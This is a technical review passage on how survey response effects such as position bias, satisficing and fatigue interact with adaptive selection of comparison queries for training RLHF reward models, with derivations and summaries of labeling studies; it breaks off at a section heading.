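# Survey response effects in adaptively chosen comparison queries for reward modeling

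## Comparison queries, adaptive selection and how people answer questions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or the path of a robot arm, to predict how much people would prefer that output to others. Training a system takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human choices, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores in place of people for the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes its appeal to the difficulty of writing a formula for good behavior by hand. Nobody has such a formula for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and a system that optimizes a rough one may exploit its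 loopholes.

Most of the choices come from comparison queries, in which a respondent sees two outputs, sometimes more, and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to chatbots. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer read "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the respondent preferred it. Developers ask for comparisons because judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The respondent may be a paid labeler, an ordinary user or, increasingly, another AI model that acts as judge.

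Survey researchers have spent decades finding out how the form of a question changes the answer. They call many of these changes response effects. Here, a response effect means any systematic influence on answers that comes from how a question is asked or answered rather than from the respondent's opinion. Such effects matter for reward models because the standard method of fitting a reward model treats every answer as evidence of preference.

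### Fitting scores to choices

Write the reward gap, the difference in true score between outputs A and B, as Δ. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, turns the gap into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then Δ = 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. A close pair is one whose gap is near zero for the respondent.

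Fitting estimates the scores from the recorded choices. For every choice, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to it, and it adjusts the scores to maximize the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. If 73 of 100 respondents choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(73/27), about 0.99. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices can reveal only the gaps between scores, not an absolute level of quality. In a language-model reward model, the scores come from a neural network, which turns the prompt and the output into a long list of numbers (features) and takes a weighted sum of them. With the features held fixed, the fit amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' feature lists.

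Now suppose that five more of the 100 respondents choose A only because it is on the left. The count becomes 78 to 22, and the fitted gap rises from 0.99 to 1.27, more than a quarter, because the formula attributes every choice to the gap. Some versions add a reliability parameter β for the respondent, which multiplies the gap so that a careless labeler's choices are closer to an even split. This helps with random carelessness, but it cannot represent a tendency to choose the left option, because at a gap of zero the formula still predicts an even split whatever the value of β.

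### The adaptive loop

A developer can draw the pairs at random from a pool and send them all out at once. Adaptive selection, which machine-learning researchers also call active learning, uses the answers so far to choose the next query:

1. Score the candidates. A selection rule (or acquisition function) gives each available pair a number that estimates how much an answer to it would improve the reward model.
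2. Ask. The pair with the highest number goes to a respondent.
3. Update. The program refits the reward model with the new answer included.
4. Repeat, with fresh numbers for all remaining pairs.

The next query is the pair q that maximizes A<sub>t</sub>(q), where A<sub>t</sub> is the selection rule after t answers. The rule changes with each answer, so one respondent's choice helps determine which pair the next respondent sees. Many rules favor pairs whose outcome the current reward model cannot predict. In practice, a program often selects a batch of pairs at each turn, which weakens this dependence but does not remove it.

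Adaptive selection is meant to save money. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, describe the goal as the best model performance "with the fewest expensive human labels". They note that a survey team fixes its sample size before collection, based on the margin of error it can tolerate, whereas an active-learning team decides during collection and stops when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), a method for teaching robots by comparison, each participant answered only six queries per task, so a single answer given for the wrong reason would make up a sixth of that participant's data for the task.

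### How people answer a question

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) brought the usual four-step account of how people answer questions to machine-learning researchers. Respondents first work out what the question and its options mean. They then search memory for relevant information, form a judgment from what they find, and match that judgment to one of the options. They may also return to an earlier step, since reading the options can change how they understand the question.

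For the query about South Africa, the labeler has to understand both answers and decide what "better" covers, recall who holds the office (retrieval), weigh a bare name against a hedged sentence (judgment), and click an answer (mapping). Each step can fail in its own way. A labeler who does not know who the president is may fall back on tone or length, and one who finds the two answers equally good still has to click one if the screen has no button for a tie.

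Wording alone can change how people answer a question. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman et al., 2023) cites a well-known pair of survey questions, one asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and the other whether it should "allow" them. People answer the two differently, even though both are about the same policy. Opinion questions are more susceptible to such influences than factual questions, and "which is better?" is usually an opinion question.

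Two of the effects concern effort and knowledge. *Satisficing* means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Eye-tracking shows that survey respondents leave some options unread in "select all that apply" lists. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question, such as a survey respondent who has never thought about a farm-subsidy bill but still ticks "oppose" when asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contain many non-attitudes.

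The answer options can also bias responses. *Acquiescence* is a tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the content. A long series of yes/no questions about one's habits encourages it because "yes" is an easy answer to each. An *option position effect* is a shift toward an option because of its position, such as first or second, or left or right. Survey researchers see an extreme form in grids of questions, where some people choose the first answer in every row.

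Other effects come from what the respondent has just seen. A *query order effect* is a change in an answer caused by earlier queries. For example, reports of crime victimization depend on the order of the survey questions. *Assimilation* is judging an item as more like the items seen just before it. Thinking about an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical. *Contrast* is judging an item as less like those items, as when people look shorter next to someone very tall.

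The last term, *endogeneity bias*, refers to a statistical consequence rather than a habit of respondents. It arises when errors in earlier answers help decide which query comes next. A small version occurs in surveys where a "yes" triggers follow-up questions. Some respondents learn to answer "no" instead, and the false answer removes the follow-ups from the interview.

### Where labeling resembles a survey

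Labeling tasks look much like web surveys. In both, a person reads a prompt and picks from a closed set of answers, and the question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion. Eckman and colleagues also list differences between the two, which do not all support the same conclusion.

A survey has many different questions and ends when they run out, whereas labelers judge a long series of similar items and often continue until they choose to stop. They can judge each item against similar ones nearby, and they have time to get bored, so one would expect order effects and satisficing to be at least as strong as in a questionnaire. Eckman and colleagues make the same guess about fatigue and boredom in their 2026 course. When labelers choose when to stop, those who stay longest also supply the most data.

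Survey questions usually concern the respondent, while labeling tasks concern an outside object such as an image or a news article. Some survey problems should therefore be milder in labeling, since a labeler has little reason to hide the truth about a photo out of embarrassment. Comparison queries for RLHF fall somewhere in between, because they concern an outside object but are often meant to measure the labeler's own taste.

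Surveys and reward models also differ in purpose. A survey estimates a quantity in a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. A reward model learns which features of an output are associated with being chosen. If tired labelers drift toward longer answers on some topics and shorter ones on others, the errors may cancel on average, but the reward model will still learn both biases.

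### From the screen layout to the trained model

Kern and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the design of a labeling screen affects the model trained on the labels. They recruited 917 labelers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid participants, to label 3,000 English-language tweets. Each person marked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each labeler to one of five screen layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout, nearly 45,000 in all. The tweets and definitions were the same in every layout.

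They then trained BERT, a language model common in text classification at the time, separately on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 of the tweets. They tested each trained model on the other 750, with labels pooled from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, shown in the last two columns, averages the model's success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

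| Screen layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
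| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as we would expect if people satisfice by ticking one box and moving on. Among the split layouts, the label that came second usually got fewer marks, except for offensive language on alternating screens. Kern and colleagues suspected order and fatigue effects but could not separate them, and they regretted not testing the single screen with the options reversed.

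Differences of two or three points in accuracy are modest and hard to interpret, because no layout supplies true labels to test against. Models did no better when tested on the layout they were trained on than when tested on another. The trained models' agreement with one another on the test tweets is more informative. For offensive language, the four models from split layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75, so the layout changed what the model learned. Eckman and colleagues read the result as favoring two screens over one, but Kern and colleagues themselves saw no clear winner among the five layouts.

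This evidence is early and comes from ordinary labeling. The tweets were a fixed set, no algorithm chose the next one, and the labels were categories, not comparisons. For comparison data, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a separate work from the one by Liu and colleagues, describes biases that pass easily to the final model, such as prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the choice.

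*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same group, puts the findings in statistical terms by splitting the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeler, and situational noise such as fatigue or distraction. In 500 sentence pairs that four people had labeled for logical consequence, error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), then between labelers (0.30), then between trials (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but this figure needs some caution because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the same labels. The ordering matters for adaptive selection because it controls the items directly and has much less control over the people.

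In the other follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven language models labeled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. A model's labels agreed almost perfectly when the same design was repeated (a median of 0.91, again with 0 as chance), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Among designs that did not ask for a confidence rating, the share of tweets marked offensive varied 1.4 times as much as it had across the human layouts, and the share marked as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios are rough because the models' designs were not identical to the human layouts.

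Asking for both labels together also moved the human and AI rates of "offensive" in opposite directions, lowering the human rate by 6 percentage points and raising the AI rate by nearly 3. A developer who pilots a query on people therefore cannot assume that the result holds for an AI judge. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on these labels, and whether the larger swings carry through to a trained model remains untested.

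### Whose needs the selection rule serves

If one item affects how a labeler judges the next, an algorithm that chooses the order of items also influences how those judgments are distorted. Eckman and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, writing that "active learning considers only the model's needs, not the labelers'". They argued that the algorithm should account for contrast and assimilation where context effects are large, but knew of no research that had considered the needs of both the model and the labelers. They also noted that random ordering, the usual remedy in surveys, is incompatible with active learning.

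An earlier attempt, *Modeling Human Annotation Errors to Design Bias-Aware Systems for Social Stream Processing* (Pandey, Castillo and Purohit, 2019), built an active-learning method for sorting tweets about hurricanes that accounts for labelers' forgetting. The fuller version, *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2020), included a small crowd experiment. Labelers worked through a sequence in which a rare category, people affected by the disaster, appeared twice early on and then once more after a long gap. Error rates at the three appearances were 0.32, 0.18 and 0.48, from 44 responses. The high error rate at the last appearance could reflect fatigue as easily as forgetting, but a second group saw the same category at even intervals and had an error rate of only 0.18 on the late item, which favors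 forgetting.

The algorithm first picks tweets that the classifier finds uncertain, with a predicted probability between 30% and 70%. It then drops tweets from the category that seems most likely to cause errors at that point, based on past prediction errors and the time since the category last appeared. Pandey and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated labelers, whose errors followed a forgetting curve they chose. Their work shows that a selection rule can account for the labeler's likely errors, though the task was to categorize items rather than compare them.

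Work since 2024 has paid more attention to the respondent, mostly to the effort of answering. A master's thesis, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), matches queries to labelers by their mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy. Its author found no published figures for how much fatigue harms labeling, so tried two assumed values, and again simulated the labels. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) models how the order of items affects the time people need to check whether names in a text point to the right database entry. Checking n items takes n times a base time, plus extra time for each switch to an unrelated name. The model does not include any effect of order on the answers themselves.

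*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) mentions an existing rule for selecting comparison queries that weighs the uncertainty of a query against the person's ability to answer it. Participants in the *CRED* study rated its queries 6 out of 7 for ease of comparison, against 4.5 and 5 for two rival methods, and found them less mentally demanding. The robot study *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also measured workload. Comparisons required far less physical effort than guiding the robot by hand (3.8 against 31.7), and the researchers found no evidence of added mental load. But people gave these ratings after the fact, and an easy query can still be biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses bias more directly, proposing as a hypothesis for audits to test that working conditions shift what labelers reward.

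Eckman and colleagues' remark needs amending, since researchers have begun to account for labelers' memory, fatigue and effort when choosing items. But none of these projects presents a rule for selecting comparison queries that predicts how one pair will bias the answer to the next and corrects for that bias when choosing pairs.

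## Which pairs adaptive selection puts in front of people

A selection rule influences response effects even when its formula contains nothing about respondents, because it determines how hard the queries are. A labeler who sees one excellent answer and one useless answer will choose the excellent one wherever it appears on the screen. If the two are about equally good, position, fatigue or the previous query can determine the choice. Common selection rules differ considerably in how often they pick such close pairs.

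Most of them start from the reward model's current predictions. Write p for the predicted probability that a respondent chooses output A. The simplest rule, entropy sampling, picks the pair with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, p equals 0.5 only when the predicted gap is zero, so entropy sampling favors close pairs. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) plotted the pairs that several selection rules chose in a toy problem where the outputs were points on a plane. Entropy sampling mostly paired points with nearly the same score. Market researchers similarly favor closely matched options in adaptive questionnaires, a practice they call utility balance.

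### Volume removal and the identical pair

Researchers who teach robots by comparison have often used a rule called volume removal. The program keeps many hypotheses about what the person wants, each a different list of weights on features such as speed or distance from obstacles. After each answer, it multiplies the credence of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, so hypotheses that predicted the other answer lose most of their credence. The "volume" removed is the total credence lost, and the rule picks the query with the largest expected loss.

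For two options the calculation is short. Let p̄ be the average, over all hypotheses, of the probability that the person chooses A. If the person does choose A, a share p̄ of the credence survives and 1 − p̄ disappears. If the person chooses B, the loss is p̄. Weighting each loss by its probability gives

$$\text{expected loss} = \bar p(1-\bar p)+(1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

which reaches its maximum of one half at p̄ = 0.5.

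Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the person identical outputs maximizes this formula, even though the answer contains no information. With two identical outputs, every hypothesis predicts an even split, so p̄ is 0.5 and the expected loss is one half, the highest possible for a two-option query. With K identical options, the loss is 1 − 1/K, which is also the maximum, because the squares of K probabilities that sum to one add up to at least 1/K. In the two-option case, either answer halves every hypothesis's credence, so when the program rescales the credences to sum to one, they return to their previous values.

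Volume removal nevertheless works tolerably in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimizer usually gets stuck at a different query, one that is only locally optimal and may be informative. But the method still produces near-ties. In their example, a robot does not know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally plausible. The owner is asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second because that comparison splits the hypotheses in half, even though nobody can answer it by watching.

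### Information gain subtracts the respondent's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the weights w. One can write the expected information gain as a difference between two entropies:

$$I = \underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{model's uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]}_{\text{respondent's uncertainty}}$$

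The first term is high when the model cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person's answer would be uncertain even if their preferences were known exactly. For two identical outputs, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. For a query on which half of the hypotheses predict A with near certainty and the other half predict B, the first term is again 1 bit but the second is close to zero, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. Volume removal gives both queries the same score.

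The second term has a large effect in intermediate cases. If half of the hypotheses put the reward gap at +3 and the other half at −3, the formula gives a gain of 0.72 bits. If the gaps are +0.4 and −0.4 instead, the model still gives each output a 50% chance of winning, but the gain falls to 0.03 bits because a person with such a slight preference would often choose the output they like less.

In simulations with 100 randomly drawn reward functions per task, selecting queries by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on all four robot tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially in early queries. Adding an "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers under both rules, and volume removal no longer favored identical pairs. Bıyık and colleagues also assigned each query a penalty, such as one for the time it takes, and proved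 that the program should stop once no remaining query's value exceeds its penalty.

They then tried the two rules on people, 15 in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks and 12 with a Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in shuffled order, and rated how easy each choice had been. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart when answering those questions, and they preferred the behavior the robot learned from them. The samples were small. Shuffling hid which rule had produced each question, but it also let any carry-over between questions affect both rules, so the study cannot show how either rule's sequence would work alone.

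### Ensembles and optimal designs

Another way to find informative queries is to train several reward models on the same answers and look for pairs on which they disagree. The influential paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this rule. The program sampled many pairs of short clips of behavior, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and chose the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. The paper describes the rule as a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse in some tasks. Identical clips are not a problem for this rule, because every model predicts 0.5 for them and the variance is zero.

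*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, using a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The method first picks a promising answer, then chooses a second answer to compare it with in one of two ways. One uses the variance of the predicted win probability. The other, a "sparring" mode, draws the second answer from the other strong candidates, which tends to pair answers of similar quality.

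The remaining family comes from the statistical theory of experimental design. Let x be the difference between the two outputs' feature lists, so that the reward gap is the weighted sum Δ = w·x. Liu and colleagues' survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the Fisher information of one query, a standard measure of how precisely an answer pins down the weights:

$$\mathcal{I}(q)=p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

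The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 for an exact tie and shrinks toward zero as the outcome becomes predictable. The factor xx<sup>⊤</sup> grows with the difference between the outputs' features. A D-optimal design chooses the set of queries whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. For a single new query added to earlier answers, this means maximizing p(1 − p)s², where s is the standard error of the model's current estimate of that pair's gap.

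Shen and colleagues illustrate the first factor with chess, where a game between a world champion and a novice reveals little about either player. They recommend pairs with varied features and moderate reward differences. In their toy problem, the D-optimal rule chose varied points, including many anchors that it often compared with several other points. It also ranked first among the eight rules they tested on language-model data, but an existing reward model supplied all the answers in those tests, so human response effects could not influence the ranking. A simpler design ignores p and maximizes only the feature contrast.

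Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for giving more weight to close pairs. They object that designs of this type use only the width of the confidence interval around each gap. The better output is already clear when an interval lies wholly above zero, even if it is wide, but remains uncertain when a narrow interval includes zero. Their greedy rule scores a pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of its predicted gap.

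They illustrate the benefit with d unrelated pairs, one with a tiny gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. To rank every pair correctly, a rule based on width needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For ten pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 answers versus 110, with about 100 of the 110 going to the near-tie.

Comparing two pairs shows how strongly each rule favors pairs with a small predicted gap. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 0 for one pair and 3 for the other, with the same small standard error s for both. The scores below for information gain and disagreement are approximations for small s, and the ratios are calculated from the formulas.

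| Selection rule | Score of a pair | Score of two identical outputs | Score at gap 0 divided by score at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | H(p) | highest possible | 3.6 |
| Volume removal | 2p(1 − p) | highest possible | 5.5 |
| Information gain | ½ p(1 − p)s² | zero | 5.5 |
| D-optimal design | p(1 − p)s² | zero | 5.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | [p(1 − p)]²s² | zero | 31 |
| Feature contrast alone | grows with x | zero | 1 |
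| Largest predicted gap | size of the gap | zero | 0 |

Ensemble disagreement has the strongest bias toward close pairs once the models' estimates are similar. A given difference between their estimates of the reward gap changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 0.5, and taking the variance squares this effect.

### Why informative answers are easy to push

The following result is a derivation from the Bradley–Terry formula and not a measurement on people. Suppose that something unrelated to quality, such as a habit of choosing the left option, adds a constant push b to the gap:

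$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+b)}}$$

The derivative of P with respect to b measures how sensitive the answer is to the push. For a small push, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability without the push.

Now compute how much information the answer carries about Δ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Fisher information is the squared slope of the probability divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope with respect to Δ is also p(1 − p), because Δ and b enter the formula in the same way, and so

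$$\mathcal{I}(\Delta)=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

How informative a pair's answer is about the gap and how much a push can change that answer are both given by p(1 − p). A rule that selects pairs with high p(1 − p) therefore also selects pairs with susceptible answers, whether or not its designer considered response effects.

If b = 0.4, the push raises the probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.60 when the gap is 0, and from 0.953 to 0.968 when the gap is 3. Out of 100 respondents, about ten change their answer on the close pair and one or two on the other.

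However, a change in the answers does not translate directly into an error in the scores. If the program fits the gap of one pair from that pair's answers alone, it will recover Δ + b, an error of 0.4 whether the true gap is 0 or 3. That error turns a true gap of −3 into −2.6 and leaves the ranking intact, but it turns −0.1 into +0.3 and reverses the ranking. In the second case, 57% of respondents will choose the worse output, and further answers will only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking. A rule such as Zhao and Jun's would spend most of its budget on that pair. Like the other rules above, it is based on the assumption that a close pair is noisy and that repetition will average the noise away, but repetition does not remove a constant push.

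### Close in score, different in content

The two outputs in a useful pair need not look alike. Information about the reward weights depends on the feature contrast x as well as on p(1 − p), and two outputs with very different features can have equal scores.

A respondent who values accuracy and brevity equally will be indifferent between answers A and B if A is three units more accurate and three units less concise, or if both differences are only a tenth of a unit. In either pair, a push of 0.4 toward A raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 60%. But the first pair carries 900 times as much information about the relative weight of accuracy and brevity, because information grows with the square of the contrast. A program that learns from the first pair alone will overestimate the weight of accuracy relative to brevity by 0.4/3, or 0.13, while one that learns from the second alone will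 overestimate it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. A large feature contrast therefore reduces the error that a constant push causes in the learned weights, but closeness in score does not.

This gives the D-optimal rule an advantage over entropy sampling that is unrelated to efficiency. Entropy sampling scores the two pairs equally, while the D-optimal rule scores the first much higher. People may or may not find such a trade-off easy to judge, but the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the two pairs are equally hard because it depends only on the gap.

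The formulas also use the model's predicted gap, which may be far from the respondent's. Suppose the model predicts a tie and its error is normally distributed. If the standard error is 3, as it might be early on, only about 13% of such pairs have a true gap within half a point of zero, so most of them are easy for the respondent. If the standard error is 0.5, the share rises to 68%.

For this reason, information gain can begin with easy questions and drift toward close pairs. Early on, the hypotheses differ enough that the program can find pairs on which they make confident, opposite predictions. Later they agree on most of the large gaps, and the formula reduces to ½ p(1 − p)s², as in the table. The early drop in wrong answers in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues fits this account. In their user study, they reported ease as an average over all queries, so the results cannot show whether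 people found the later questions harder.

Finally, the derivation treats b as constant. If people satisfice more when two outputs are hard to tell apart, b may be larger on close pairs, and the calculation would then understate the problem.

### Rules that look for large gaps

Other rules, such as maximum-difference sampling, instead pick the pair with the largest predicted gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the usual justification, which is an assumption that such pairs yield more reliable supervision. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer at a gap of 3 is much harder for a response effect to change than an answer at a tie, but it carries less than a fifth as much information about the gap.

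Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the idea on a large scale. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote candidate answers, and a reward model estimated a range for each candidate's score. The researchers then compared ways of picking two candidates:

- DeltaUCB, one of their two new rules, takes the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, from the top of one candidate's range to the bottom of another's.
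- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), the other new rule, draws a random score from each range and takes the highest candidate, then draws again and takes the lowest.
- Double Thompson sampling, an older method, takes the highest candidate in both draws, so it tends to match two strong answers.
- InfoMax takes the pair with the widest uncertainty about which answer will win. For ranges of equal width, this favors candidates with similar predicted scores.

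Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting choices both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a separate reward model. In fine-tuning, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which favor pairs with large gaps, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.023 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for InfoMax. They attribute this to a cleaner signal, because the older methods find good answers but leave little difference between them to learn from.

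The evidence for reward models is weaker. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, DeltaUCB gained 0.339 and DRTS 0.312, against 0.297 for InfoMax and 0.224 for double Thompson sampling. But when the researchers repeated the two new methods with five random seeds, they gained only 0.282 and 0.277 on average, no better than the single InfoMax run. The researchers note that randomly chosen pairs did well on this test, and suggest that variety matters more for reward models than the size of the gap.

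A large language model, rather than people, answered these queries. It scored each candidate separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the candidate with the higher average won. Because the answers were not shown side by side, the model could not favor the left or right option, and a near-tie produced a definite winner instead of a random choice. The results therefore show how large gaps affect training, but not how much human response error these rules would avoid.

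A large gap also does not protect against every bias. If a reward model has wrongly learned to value length, the pairs with the largest predicted gaps will often contain one long answer and one short one, and respondents who also prefer longer answers will confirm the error. The derivation covers only a bias that is the same for every pair, not one that grows with a feature of the outputs such as length.

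### Modeling the respondent's noise, attention and effort

Several selection rules from 2026 replace the Bradley–Terry model of how people answer with a more realistic one. None of them accounts for bias toward an option regardless of its content, but they change which pairs people see.

The simplest extension accounts for reliability by choosing the respondent together with the query. Liu and colleagues' survey describes methods that do this using a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the gap. Each answer then provides β²p(1 − p) of information about the gap, so a respondent with β = 2 supplies four times as much information on an exact tie as one with β = 1. If a push of 0.4 is added after the multiplication, it shifts the fitted gap by 0.2 for the more reliable respondent, compared with 0.4 for the other. Under this model, close pairs should go to the most reliable people. Liu and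 colleagues point out that many such methods assume a person is equally reliable on every topic, although the same person may judge some prompts well and others badly.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, estimate β from a user's answers while learning what the user wants from an assistive robot. Their rule picks the trial that should most reduce uncertainty near the boundary where the user is indifferent, so it tends to pick close comparisons. They tested it on 30 simulated users. When they measured accuracy, they left out pairs in which no outcome differed by at least 5% of its range, reasoning that a user could barely notice so small a difference. The same threshold could also be used to filter the queries.

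*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* builds this difficulty into the model of the answer. It represents the user's ideal as a point, for instance a favorite shade of blue, and assumes that judgments become noisier for items further away from it. With d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> as the squared distances of the two items from the ideal, and σ₀ as the noise level,

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}},\qquad f=\frac{d_B-d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2+d_B^2}}$$

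With σ₀ = 0.25, the user picks the nearer item 95% of the time when the two items lie 1 and 2 units from the ideal, but only 63% of the time when they lie 10 and 11 units from it. Under this model, answers are unreliable when the items are nearly identical or both far from what the user wants. Maximizing information gain then leads to pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

However, this remedy doesn't account for the smallest difference a person can see, because dividing every distance by 100 leaves f unchanged. As the program gets closer to the ideal shade, it can propose pairs of blues that a real user can't tell apart, and the formula can still predict confident answers.

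Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) account for effort in *Beyond Labels* by dividing a query's expected information by the effort it is expected to take. They timed people as they judged the sentiment of words. Labeling one word as positive or negative took about 4.4 seconds, picking and labeling the most extreme of four words took 6.5, and ranking four words took 17.3. Simulated annotators based on human data then needed 1,310, 468 and 191 queries respectively to train a classifier to 75% accuracy. Multiplying the number of queries by the time per query gives about 95, 51 and 55 minutes, so ranking needs the fewest queries but saves no time over picking. The model estimates effort only from the type of question and the number of items, so the selection rule doesn't penalize sets whose items are hard to tell apart.

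In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu assume that people cannot weigh every feature at once. They give each feature an attention parameter, and a feature with zero attention does not affect the predicted choice. The program identifies features that earlier demonstrations left unclear, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a person. It then picks pairs by information gain, starting from a belief that is deliberately vague about those features. It can also show an explanation before the query, naming the unclear feature and asking the respondent to focus on it.

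Twelve people tried all four combinations of the vague starting belief and the explanation, answering ten queries for each of two tasks, with every query depending on their earlier answers. The starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, while the starting belief had no measurable effect on workload. The program also uses the starting belief to estimate the reward, so the belief's benefit may not come only from better pairs.

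The study is one of the few in which people answered truly adaptive queries, but the researchers told participants what the robot should do, so the results show how well people convey assigned goals rather than their own tastes. In survey terms, the explanation also changes the question wording, because participants judge which cup is at a better distance from the person instead of which movement is better overall. In simulations with a single unclear feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined with more queries because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much weight to give the named feature.

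## Low effort and missing opinions on close comparisons

A push of fixed size changes more answers on close pairs than on others, and there is reason to think the push itself is also larger there. In 1991 the social psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed what became the main theory of low effort in surveys. He argued that people satisfice (settle for a good-enough answer) more when a question is harder and less when they are more able and motivated. Krosnick and Alwin had already examined an early version of this idea in *Satisficing* (1987), using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey.

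Satisficing comes in degrees. In the milder form, respondents still search memory and form a judgment, but incompletely or in a biased way. In the stronger form, they skip both steps and look for an answer that will pass. Krosnick listed the signs:

- choosing the first option that seems reasonable
- agreeing with a statement whatever its content
- endorsing the status quo over change
- giving many different items the same rating
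- answering "don't know"
- picking at random

Several of these have close counterparts in comparison queries. A labeler may find the first answer acceptable and click it without finishing the other one, or click the same side on query after query. A labeler may also choose based on a cue that takes no reading, such as length.

### What long sessions do to answers

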